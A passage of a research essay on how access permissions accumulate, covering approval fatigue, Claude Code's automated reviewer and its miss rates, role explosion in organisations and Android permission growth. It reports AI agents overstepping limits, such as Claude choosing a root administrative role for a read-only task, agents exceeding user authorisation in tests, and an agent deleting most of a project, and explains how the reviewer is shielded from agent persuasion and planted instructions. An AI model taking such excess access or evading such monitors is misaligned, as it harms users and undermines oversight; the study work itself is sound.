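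Partial information about a denial may not be enough to keep people from granting too much access. In the Multiview study, the log for the folder problem contained the message "search permissions are missing on a component of the path". This identifies the kind of permission, since search is another name for execute permission on a folder, but not which folder lacks it. Three participants pasted the message into a search engine and copied a command that gave every user of the machine access to all the folders on the path.

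AI agents also get both kinds of message. A refusal under the Model Context Protocol should name the permissions the operation needs. When Codex's sandbox blocks a download, the model may have to guess, much as the vsftpd administrator did.

### Whether AI models choose narrower fixes

AI models have some advantages over the administrators in these studies. A coding agent can quickly read a server's source code, which usually contains the details missing from the log. Very few administrators did this. An agent can also try several narrow fixes on a copy of the system, while a person with a user waiting may settle for the first fix that works. But models learn from public text, which probably includes many forum answers that recommend granting full access.

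An incident at Anthropic shows that a recent model can still choose far too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, chose a cloud role with full administrative control at the root of the account, the level above everything else in the account. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of approval prompts, caught the mismatch and blocked the action.

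Claude was setting up new access, and Anthropic mentions no earlier denial, so the incident is evidence about how much access a model grants, but not about whether it widens access after a failure. It is a single case that Anthropic chose to show its classifier working. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude picks a suitable role, so there is no rate to compare with the 22 insecure fixes in 50 attempts.

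Claude made the same kind of mistake as the participants who made the volunteer an admission officer. It chose an existing role that included the necessary access and a great deal more. The classifier could check that role against an unusually clear limit, because the request specified read-only access to billing information. An agent that hits a denial while repairing a build is often given no such limit. Its instructions are to get the build working, and the error message includes, at best, the name of the operation that failed.

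A fair comparison would give models and people the same denials, then replay requests as Multiview does and count the accesses each fix adds. Testing only whether the refused request now succeeds would be useless here, because all five fixes for the scripts folder would pass, including the one with 18,399 unneeded accesses.

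## How carefully requests for access are approved

A request for far too much access does no harm if the person who receives it rejects it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. It reported that users had approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The difference suggests that people read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to object to. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or based on a misunderstanding of the task, while most permission prompts probably concern routine commands such as running a test. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who made no mistakes would approve 99.9 percent of them, almost the same as a user who approved every prompt without reading it. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence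 of how carefully people review requests.

### Planted commands

A better test includes requests that people clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran even if approved.

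The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6 percent), while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

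Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as similar requests pile up. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50, so some of the late testers may have been hasty from the start.

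The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. A developer with a real database at stake would probably catch more. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The result is good evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous command when they are supposed to be supervising an agent, but it is a poor estimate of how often developers do so at work.

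Anthropic also studied sessions on real projects from May and June 2026, using a model to grade those its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

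### Fewer prompts in plainer language

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach.

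Several features of the experiment made refusal easier. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and so many of the actions were unrequested that refusing was a normal part of the task. The standard was also different, because an action could be overreach without being dangerous. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had asked for but that was unlikely to hurt anyone.

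In another of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants in this group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, so there is no sign that they looked harder at the prompts that remained. Removing harmless prompts should have helped if fatigue alone explained bad approvals, although eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

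### What developers report

Developers vary in how carefully they say they review permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after seeing so many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

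Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. The same caution applies to standing rules. However, 76.6 percent of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem much less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, a difference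 that was not statistically significant.

Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Perhaps developers who follow the subject are more candid about their own shortcuts. Either way, knowing about the risk did not make most of these developers review requests closely.

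Neither survey used a random sample, and both relied on self-reports. Respondents probably review requests less carefully than they reported.

### Damage after approval

Public reports suggest some reasons why approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents had misused files or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. Because people file such reports when they find a problem, the counts cannot show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

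A permission prompt usually shows a command, but the command may reveal little about what it will do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file outside the project. Codex displayed a dense one-line script and offered to stop asking about commands beginning with "sed -i", which edit files in place. The task needed one edit, but the saved rule would allow edits to any file the user's account can change.

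### How approval changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users, according to the study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

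Experienced users thus seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may come from users switching to settings they already preferred.

The approval rate also leaves out much of the oversight users provide. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. They pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, mostly by correcting the agent once its turn had finished. Later corrections are useful for fixing code, but they come too late if the agent has already leaked a key. Stopping or correcting an agent also doesn't remove any of its permissions, so a user can supervise closely and still let excess permissions build up.

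### The growth of standing rules

As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would reach about 75 percent in half a year. The figure includes anyone with at least one such rule, so it does not change when a user goes from one rule to 30.

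Many of these rules were extremely broad. Anthropic writes that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. In the first case, 48 percent of active users had a very broad rule, which is nearly all of the 49.5 percent who had any rules. In the second, about 24 percent of active users had one.

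Users also have ways to avoid prompts besides rules. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The growth in rules is evidence that permissions accumulate, but it does not show that failures caused the growth. Claude Code's manual mode can prompt people for approval before a command runs, so they may save rules just to avoid interruptions. To measure how much failures widen access, Anthropic would have to compare the number of rules people created shortly after a blocked or failed command with the number they created at other times.

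The damage reports contain more direct evidence of a link, but they don't show how often it occurs. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands without a sandbox pushed users to disable the sandbox entirely. In a similar case, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

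Few products help people reverse approvals. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent worked. They argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent is allowed to do, with no principled way to narrow it again. They infer this from how the products work and did not measure how users' permission rules changed over time.

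People might choose better rules if they wrote them before any task was waiting. A third group in Yan's experiment did this, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". They rarely granted permanent access when no task was waiting, though they also hadn't yet sat through hundreds of prompts.

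This group nevertheless blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 were allowed by the "allow" rules, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who had set no rules and reviewed everything. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

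### Claude Code's automated reviewer

In response, Anthropic handed most approvals to software. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The figures on standing rules predate this change.

Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, since they would let commands skip the reviewer, but it doesn't delete them. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a "python" rule can go unused for months and then take effect again.

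Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the harness handles each action:

1. Read-only tools, and actions covered by the user's remaining allow rules, run without review.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because version control normally lets the user inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else, including other shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a fast filter that answers only yes or no. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
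4. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer examines it again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent has less chance to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Tool output can contain instructions planted by an attacker, so leaving it out protects the reviewer from those. However, the reviewer also loses context. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

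For the same reason, the reviewer does not see the error message when a server refuses an action. If the agent then tries something that needs more access, the reviewer has to compare the new action with what the user asked for and cannot treat the failure as a justification. The reviewer's default rules also block the agent from changing its own permission settings, which would be the most direct way for it to gain wider access.

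When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to a person. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run, it ends the process.

The person who decides whether to approve a request for access may be a weaker check than the reviewer that has just blocked the agent. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. However, someone who has just seen three blocks has a warning that the testers lacked, and would probably look more closely.

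### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls made during its employees' work. At that rate, an agent that made 500 such calls would have about two wrongly blocked. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the reviewer missed about nine, or 17 percent. Because there were so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that miss rate is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

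On the same data, the fast filter alone missed only 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls, which would mean more than 40 false alarms in 500 such calls. The slower stage removes nearly all of those false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer could also mistake approval of one action for approval of a similar one. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks each action.

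The reviewer did much worse on requests that were ambiguous by design. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were easy to overstep. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers when some of those jobs belonged to other people. The other tasks involved deleting code branches or stored files and restarting services. Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer missed 115 of those 142.

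| Test | Unsafe actions | Missed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands from the tester study (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the reviewer saw (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% |

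The last two rows differ because Claude carried out some of the unsafe actions by editing project files, which the reviewer does not check. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17 percent, since they deliberately placed forbidden targets beside permitted ones. They also tested the early 2026 version of the reviewer, before Anthropic strengthened it against attacks and gave it more information about the project.

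None of these tests measured how well the reviewer handles grants of wider access. Few such grants will be as easy to judge as the billing role. Most excess permissions probably look more like the ambiguous tasks than the planted commands. For example, granting write access to 50 repositories is a plausible way to repair a build, and few people would call it clearly dangerous.

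## How roles and exceptions multiply in organisations

In a large organisation, someone who approves an access request may be changing a role that many people share. Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as bank teller, and anyone who holds a role gets its permissions. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009), the online copy of a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, describes a role as a set of transactions that a user can perform within an organisation.

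Roles make routine changes simple. A new teller gets the teller role on the first day, and a teller who becomes a loan officer swaps one role for another, so nobody has to list individual permissions. In *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, O'Connor and Loomis (2010) estimated that by the end of 2010 just over half of users in larger American organisations would have at least some of their permissions managed through roles.

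### Two ways to meet one refused request

Strict role-based access control never gives a permission directly to a person, so a single denied request is awkward to fix. Suppose the invented company has 40 support clerks who all hold the same role, and the payment system blocks one of them from refunding a customer. Her manager agrees that refunds are now part of her job.

The administrator can add the refund permission to the clerk role, which also gives it to 39 colleagues who don't need it. Or he can create a role that contains only the refund permission and assign it to the clerk who needs it, which avoids any excess but leaves the company with two roles to maintain instead of one. If this happens 20 times, each time with a different clerk and a different permission, the first option gives every clerk 20 extra permissions, of which each needs at most one, while the second leaves the company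 with 21 roles.

| Response to the 20 refusals | Roles to maintain | Excess permissions across all clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the clerk role each time | 1 | 20 × 39 = 780 |
| Create a small role each time | 21 | 0 |

The second row is the beginning of role explosion, in which roles become too numerous to manage easily. A long list of roles can therefore result from administrators trying to avoid broad grants. Whether it is better to widen a role or create a separate one depends on how many people need the permission. If 35 of the 40 clerks had to issue refunds, widening the role would create only five excess permissions, and few administrators would bother with a separate role.

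Franqueira and Wieringa (2012) describe the same dilemma in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect*. When an unforeseen need arises, the organisation either creates a new role or risks giving the person too much access through an existing one. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the participants who made a student volunteer an admission officer took the second option.

Roles can also multiply even when nobody has been refused access. Franqueira and Wieringa point out that people with the same job may need different permissions depending on their experience, their location or the particular records they handle. A teller on probation, for example, may have fewer permissions than other tellers. If a bank has ten jobs in eight offices and treats staff on probation differently, it could need 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 roles. Limiting doctors to their own patients' records would take a separate role for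 each doctor.

### Role counts in three organisations

The best-documented large system, at Dresdner Bank, had surprisingly few roles. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes how the bank had used roles to control access to its applications since 1990, and had more than 60 applications by the time of the study. Each role combined a job function, such as financial analyst, with an official position, such as group manager. With 368 functions and 65 positions, 23,920 roles were possible, but the bank used only about 1,300 for some 40,000 users.

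In the doctoral thesis *ORGODEX*, which builds on a 2010 paper with Scott Knight, Elliott (2018) found much higher ratios in two smaller systems: an application in a Canadian government organisation and the information system of a North American university.

| System | Users | Roles | Roles per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank, 2001 | 40,000 | About 1,300 | 3 |
| Government application, 2005 | 271 | 348 | 128 |
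| Government application, 2008 | 379 | 563 | 149 |
| University system, 2015 | 351 | 558 | 159 |

Between 2005 and 2008, the government application gained 108 users and 215 roles, or about two new roles for each additional user. Elliott also found that one administration officer in the Canadian government needed 13 roles across seven applications.

These ratios are a poor guide to how well each organisation controlled access, because the systems count different things as roles. The university has roles for posts, such as the chair of a particular department, and separate roles for tasks, such as approving grades. It assigns the task roles to the posts, so its 351 users have only 386 direct role assignments. Dresdner Bank has no separate task roles.

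The bank also avoided creating many roles by using other information about its staff. For some applications, its system checked each person's branch, so a financial adviser could open accounts only at his own branch. Without that check, the bank could have needed a separate adviser role for each of its roughly 1,000 German branches.

Having few roles can also leave many users with permissions they don't need. Dresdner's roles had about 31 users each on average, and a permission that only one of them needed would be excess for the other 30. Schaad and colleagues did not measure how many permissions went unused, so the bank's low ratio of roles to users could reflect well-designed roles or overly broad ones.

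Elliott argues that role explosion is a normal result of growth and shouldn't be dismissed as bad design, because organisations keep adding applications that support increasingly specialised work. That seems plausible, but one organisation in O'Connor and Loomis's study had created so many roles that assigning and maintaining them became an unexpected burden.

For most adopters, roles still seem to have been worthwhile. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that introducing them cost an average of $241 per employee, of which $202 was staff time, and saved about $143 per employee a year. Most of the saving came from easier maintenance of access policies. In the survey, 84 percent of organisations that used roles said maintenance had become more efficient. But the most common comment in the telephone interviews was that defining roles for some users and permissions would always cost too much. Many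 organisations therefore combined roles with access lists, which name the people who may use a resource.

### How exceptions become routine

None of the administrators Bauer and colleagues interviewed liked making exceptions for individuals, and four tried to ban such exceptions. One ran a file system in which each project group shared a folder. When two people wanted a folder that the rest of their group couldn't see, he would create it once but warn them that he didn't want to do so five times.

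Banning exceptions in the software doesn't necessarily get rid of them. Another administrator refused to add exceptions to his organisation's swipe-card system, so the security guards kept a list of people they could let into particular rooms. Anyone could apply to join the list by filling in a form at the guards' desk. As a result, the card system's records no longer showed everyone who could enter a room.

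Ideally, each employee at Dresdner Bank had one role, but the bank allowed up to four, for instance so that someone could cover for a sick colleague. Some employees held several roles permanently as part of their ordinary work, such as a clerk who worked at one branch in the morning and another in the afternoon. The system could not activate one role at a time, so these employees had the permissions of all their roles whenever they logged in.

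The other exception was for consultants and temporary staff, who were not in the personnel database. The access-control team created their accounts by hand and assigned them applications without using roles. This bypassed the bank's usual division of work, in which the personnel department decided who held each role and the access-control team decided which applications each role could use. Hundreds of people at a time got access this way.

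Hospitals cannot ban exceptions, because a refusal could delay treatment. Franqueira and Wieringa single out health care as a field where nobody can know every necessary permission in advance. A doctor who may open only her own patients' records might have to treat an unconscious stranger at night. Emergency access, often called "breaking the glass", lets her open the stranger's record anyway. She typically has to give a reason, and the system logs the access so someone can check it later.

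Emergency access usually grants less than a wider role would, since the doctor opens the record she needs and her role stays the same. But the protection depends on an auditor checking the overrides later, which becomes impractical if they are common. If each check takes five minutes, ten overrides a day take less than an hour, but 1,000 would take about 83 hours. Almost none of them would be checked, and doctors could in effect open any record, whatever their role.

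A hospital can tell whether this has happened by comparing overrides with ordinary accesses in its logs. If staff on one ward override the same refusal every day, their role is probably too narrow, and adding the permission may be safer than letting them get used to overriding. That would be failure-driven widening, but the hospital would have evidence that staff repeatedly needed the permission.

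### Separating refused requests from job changes and copying

Much of the excess access in organisations comes from job changes, and some access-control systems remove it automatically. Every night, Dresdner Bank's personnel database sent its records of staff, jobs and departments to the access-control system. When an employee left, their role assignment ended without anyone requesting it. One university in Bauer's study linked its swipe cards to the registrar's records in a similar way.

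Without such a link, access can outlast a job by years or pass to someone else. A network administrator in Bauer's study complained that departments wanted to give newcomers the accounts of people who had left. A newcomer would receive all of the former employee's permissions, and the former employee might still know the password. Bauer and colleagues also cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59 percent of the attackers were former employees and 43 percent still had authorised access. Because the study covered only attacks, it can't show how common leftover access is, but it does show that such access can be dangerous.

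Automatically removing permissions when people change jobs does not remove unnecessary permissions from the roles themselves. If Dresdner's administrators had widened a role because of one refused request, the nightly update would have left the extra permission in place and given it to every new holder. Each newcomer's excess access would then look like ordinary role membership. O'Connor and Loomis warn that roles, like people, accumulate unnecessary permissions unless somebody maintains them.

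Some methods of creating roles also make it harder to trace where excess permissions came from. In role mining, software groups the permissions people already have into roles. If several tellers have kept access from earlier jobs, the software may include that access in the new teller role, and it then appears to belong to the job. O'Connor and Loomis caution that role mining can turn an incorrect access policy into an equally incorrect one based on roles.

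The case studies show that roles multiply and that access survives job changes, but they can't show how much excess access began with refused requests. The government application's 215 additional roles are consistent with growth and specialisation, which is Elliott's explanation, but also with administrators creating a narrow role after each refusal. The reports from the banks that Sinclair and colleagues visited describe outdated access but don't record why people first received it.

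Dated records of refusals and grants would help separate these causes. For roles, researchers would also need to count how many other holders of the role ever used each added permission.

### A separate role for each agent task

Role-based access control works best when roles stay the same while the people who hold them come and go. One agent may do hundreds of different tasks, so the holder stays the same while the role it needs changes. If software works out the permissions for each task, it could also create a role for that task and delete it afterwards.

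If every task had its own role, the number of roles would depend mainly on how long each one lasted. If an agent carried out 200 tasks a day and each role existed for half an hour, Little's law would give an average of 200 × 0.5 ÷ 24, or about four roles at any time. If the company kept every role for 30 days in case the task came up again, it would have 6,000. Role explosion therefore need not be a problem for agents if the company deletes roles promptly.

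The choice between broad and narrow grants would remain, however. Software would probably build the roles from templates, such as one for repairing builds. If someone responds to a refused task by adding a permission to a template that 50 tasks use each day, the other 49 may receive it without needing it, like the clerk's 39 colleagues. Creating a new template for every unusual task would avoid this, but the templates could then multiply.

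People would also find thousands of temporary roles harder to review. One organisation in O'Connor and Loomis's survey had adopted roles mainly because managers could understand a business role but not the technical names of the permissions inside it. A manager has some idea of what a teller should be able to do, but a role that software assembles for one task and deletes half an hour later corresponds to no familiar job. The manager would have to judge its permissions against the task's instructions.

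## What mobile apps show about permission growth

Companies rarely publish how their employees' access has changed over the years, but Android apps leave a public record. Every version of an app includes a manifest file that lists the permissions the app requests. Researchers can collect old versions and count how often developers added permissions and how often they removed them. This makes apps the most direct historical test of whether permissions accumulate without being removed.

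### Who decides what an app may do

On Android, an app's developer chooses which permissions to request, and Google decides which need the user's consent. Android automatically grants "normal" permissions, such as internet access, but requires consent for "dangerous" ones, such as reading the user's contacts (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, 2026).

Early versions of Android showed users a list of an app's permissions at installation, and they had to accept them all or do without the app. Android 6.0, released in late 2015, made apps ask for each kind of sensitive access while running, as *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019) describes. Users can now refuse a request and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later in the phone's settings. Apple's iOS also asks at run time, and developers must supply a short reason that appears in the prompt.

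An app received every permission it requested under the install-time model, but under the run-time model the manifest only sets an upper limit, and the user may have granted much less. Most long-term studies count requests, so they are a better measure of what developers wanted than of what apps could do.

### Unneeded permissions in 940 apps

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) tested whether developers requested only the permissions their apps used. They downloaded 964 apps, mostly popular free ones, in October 2010. They used 24 to develop their software and analysed the other 940.

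Google's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 of the functions that apps could call. To find the rest, the researchers modified Android to record every permission check, then ran tests that called its functions. They found 1,259 functions that required a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, searched each app's compiled code for calls to these functions and for other operations that need permissions. It then compared the permissions the code could need with those the app requested in its manifest.

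The tool Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (36 percent) as over-privileged, meaning they requested at least one permission they didn't need. In a separate sample of 40 apps, the researchers checked the tool's results by hand and confirmed that 17 were over-privileged. Stowaway had wrongly flagged three of 42 permissions.

The excess was usually small. Among the over-privileged apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse, 56 percent had one unneeded permission and 94 percent had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but sometimes made mistakes.

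Many of the mistakes came from confusion. Developers mixed up permissions with similar names, or requested a permission for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested camera access without needing it, 81 percent opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture. Other developers apparently followed incorrect advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had used only for testing.

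Felt and colleagues also write that developers add unneeded permissions "in an attempt to make the application work correctly", which would mean that they widen access in response to failures. Later research cited by Prange, Knierim and colleagues in *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024) likewise found that developers who are unsure what a permission covers tend to request several so that the app runs smoothly. This explanation is plausible, but Felt's team examined finished apps and didn't watch developers respond to errors, so the study can't show how many excess permissions began with a failure.

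Android's update rules may have added to the excess permissions. At the time, an app lost automatic updates if its new version requested more permissions, so a developer could keep later updates automatic by requesting extra permissions at the start. A similar rule for agents could backfire in the same way, because people may give an agent more access at the start if every later request is slow or annoying.

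### The same apps over several years

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android itself explained less than 3 percent of either.

*Who Added that Permission to My App?* (Krutz, Munaiah and colleagues) used the saved development histories of 1,402 open-source apps. *To Update or Not to Update* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2017) is the largest of these studies by number of apps compared over time. It used regular snapshots of 380,843 apps in Google's store, taken between October 2014 and September 2016, and counted only dangerous permissions.

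| Study | Additions | Removals | Additions per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 857 | 183 | 4.7 |
| Krutz and colleagues | 4,494 | 480 | 9.4 |
| Taylor and Martinovic | 1.87% of apps per quarter | 1.42% of apps per quarter | 1.3 |

The ratios differ partly because the studies measured different things. Krutz's histories include each app's early development, when programmers were still building its basic functions, and most additions came early. Taylor and Martinovic's sample includes many apps that nobody updated, which keeps both its rates low. In an earlier study, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) found that 13.8 percent of updated apps requested additional dangerous permissions every three months.

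Removals also caught up with additions during the two years. In the first three quarters for which Taylor and Martinovic report changes, an average of 2.2 percent of apps added permissions and 1.3 percent removed some. In the last three, the averages were 1.5 and 1.6 percent. The shift roughly coincided with the arrival of run-time prompts, which let users refuse each new kind of access. However, Taylor and Martinovic did not test whether the prompts caused it, and about 40 percent of removals involved a single calendar permission that app-building software often added.

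Even in the most popular apps, growth was slow. Among apps with over a million downloads, the average number of dangerous permissions rose from 3.40 to 3.58 in about two years. At that rate, the average would take over ten years to rise by one permission.

It is harder to tell whether the additions served new functions. Wei and colleagues ran Stowaway on their apps and found that 25.2 percent were over-privileged throughout, 19.6 percent became over-privileged over time, and 11.6 percent stopped being so. The share with excess permissions therefore rose from about 37 to 45 percent. But about 84 percent of the apps changed their permissions, mostly by adding some, so many of the additions must have come with code that used them.

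That code may serve the developer more than the user. Free apps often contain advertising libraries, which are packages of outside code that can use any permission the app holds. Taylor and Martinovic found that free apps were more likely than paid ones to add permissions. *SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a navigation app whose stated reason for needing the user's location was to plan routes and find nearby vehicles. An advertising library in the app was also reading the location. Stowaway would count that permission as used, although a user who only wanted directions might consider it excessive.

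These studies support a weak form of the ratchet. Apps generally gained permissions, but developers removed them often enough that growth was neither inevitable nor fast. Removing permissions may be easier for developers than for the administrators who feared breaking someone's access, because developers can search an app's code for uses of a permission and test the app without it. In Krutz's histories, another developer later restored a removed permission in only 33 cases, about 7 percent of removals.

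Wei and colleagues found that 66 percent of phone makers' pre-installed apps were over-privileged, yet 63 percent never changed their permissions. The excess permissions probably came mostly from broad access at the start rather than from later growth.

### One approval that covers later additions

Run-time prompts still don't let users decide on every addition. Android groups related permissions, such as those for reading and sending text messages. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, an app update can add others from that group without a new prompt. In an example from Akanji and colleagues, a login app gets permission to read text messages to find security codes. A later version could add permission to send messages, and Android would grant it without asking the user.

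Akanji and colleagues examined 2.2 million apps with more than one version between 2013 and 2025. They found that 17 percent had added at least one permission in a group from which they already requested another. They also tested all nine groups on Android 16, and Android granted every added permission without a prompt. The settings page has only one switch per group, so users can't withdraw the new permission without also withdrawing the old one, a pattern the researchers call a "one-way ratchet".

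The 17 percent figure comes from manifests, so it measures how many apps could have gained access silently. Some users will have refused the original request, which would have prevented this. For 23 percent of the apps that expanded, the versions compared came from different app stores, so they may not have been successive updates on anyone's phone. The number of expanding apps peaked around 2016 and then fell sharply. The yearly counts add up to less than the study's total, so they are better evidence of the trend than of its size.

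Smaller permission groups seem to reduce silent additions. In 2018, Google moved call-log permissions into their own group and restricted which apps in its store could use call logs and text messages. By 2020, silent additions in those two groups had fallen by 80 percent from their 2017 level. The two changes came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. Broad standing rules for coding agents, such as those for "python", similarly cover later actions the user hasn't seen.

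### Apps that stop working after a refusal

A torch app doesn't need its user's location, but its developer could make it close whenever the user refuses to share it. The user can then easily fix the app by granting the permission. In this case, the party requesting access controls the failure and gains from it. The app doesn't have to learn anything, since the developer only has to write the rule once.

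Whether this pays depends on how many users give in. Suppose a user who refuses the permission is worth *u* to the developer, and one who grants it is worth *u* + *d*. The app stops working for everyone who refuses. A share *q* of them then grant the permission, and the rest delete the app. Stopping is profitable if

*q*(*u* + *d*) > *u*

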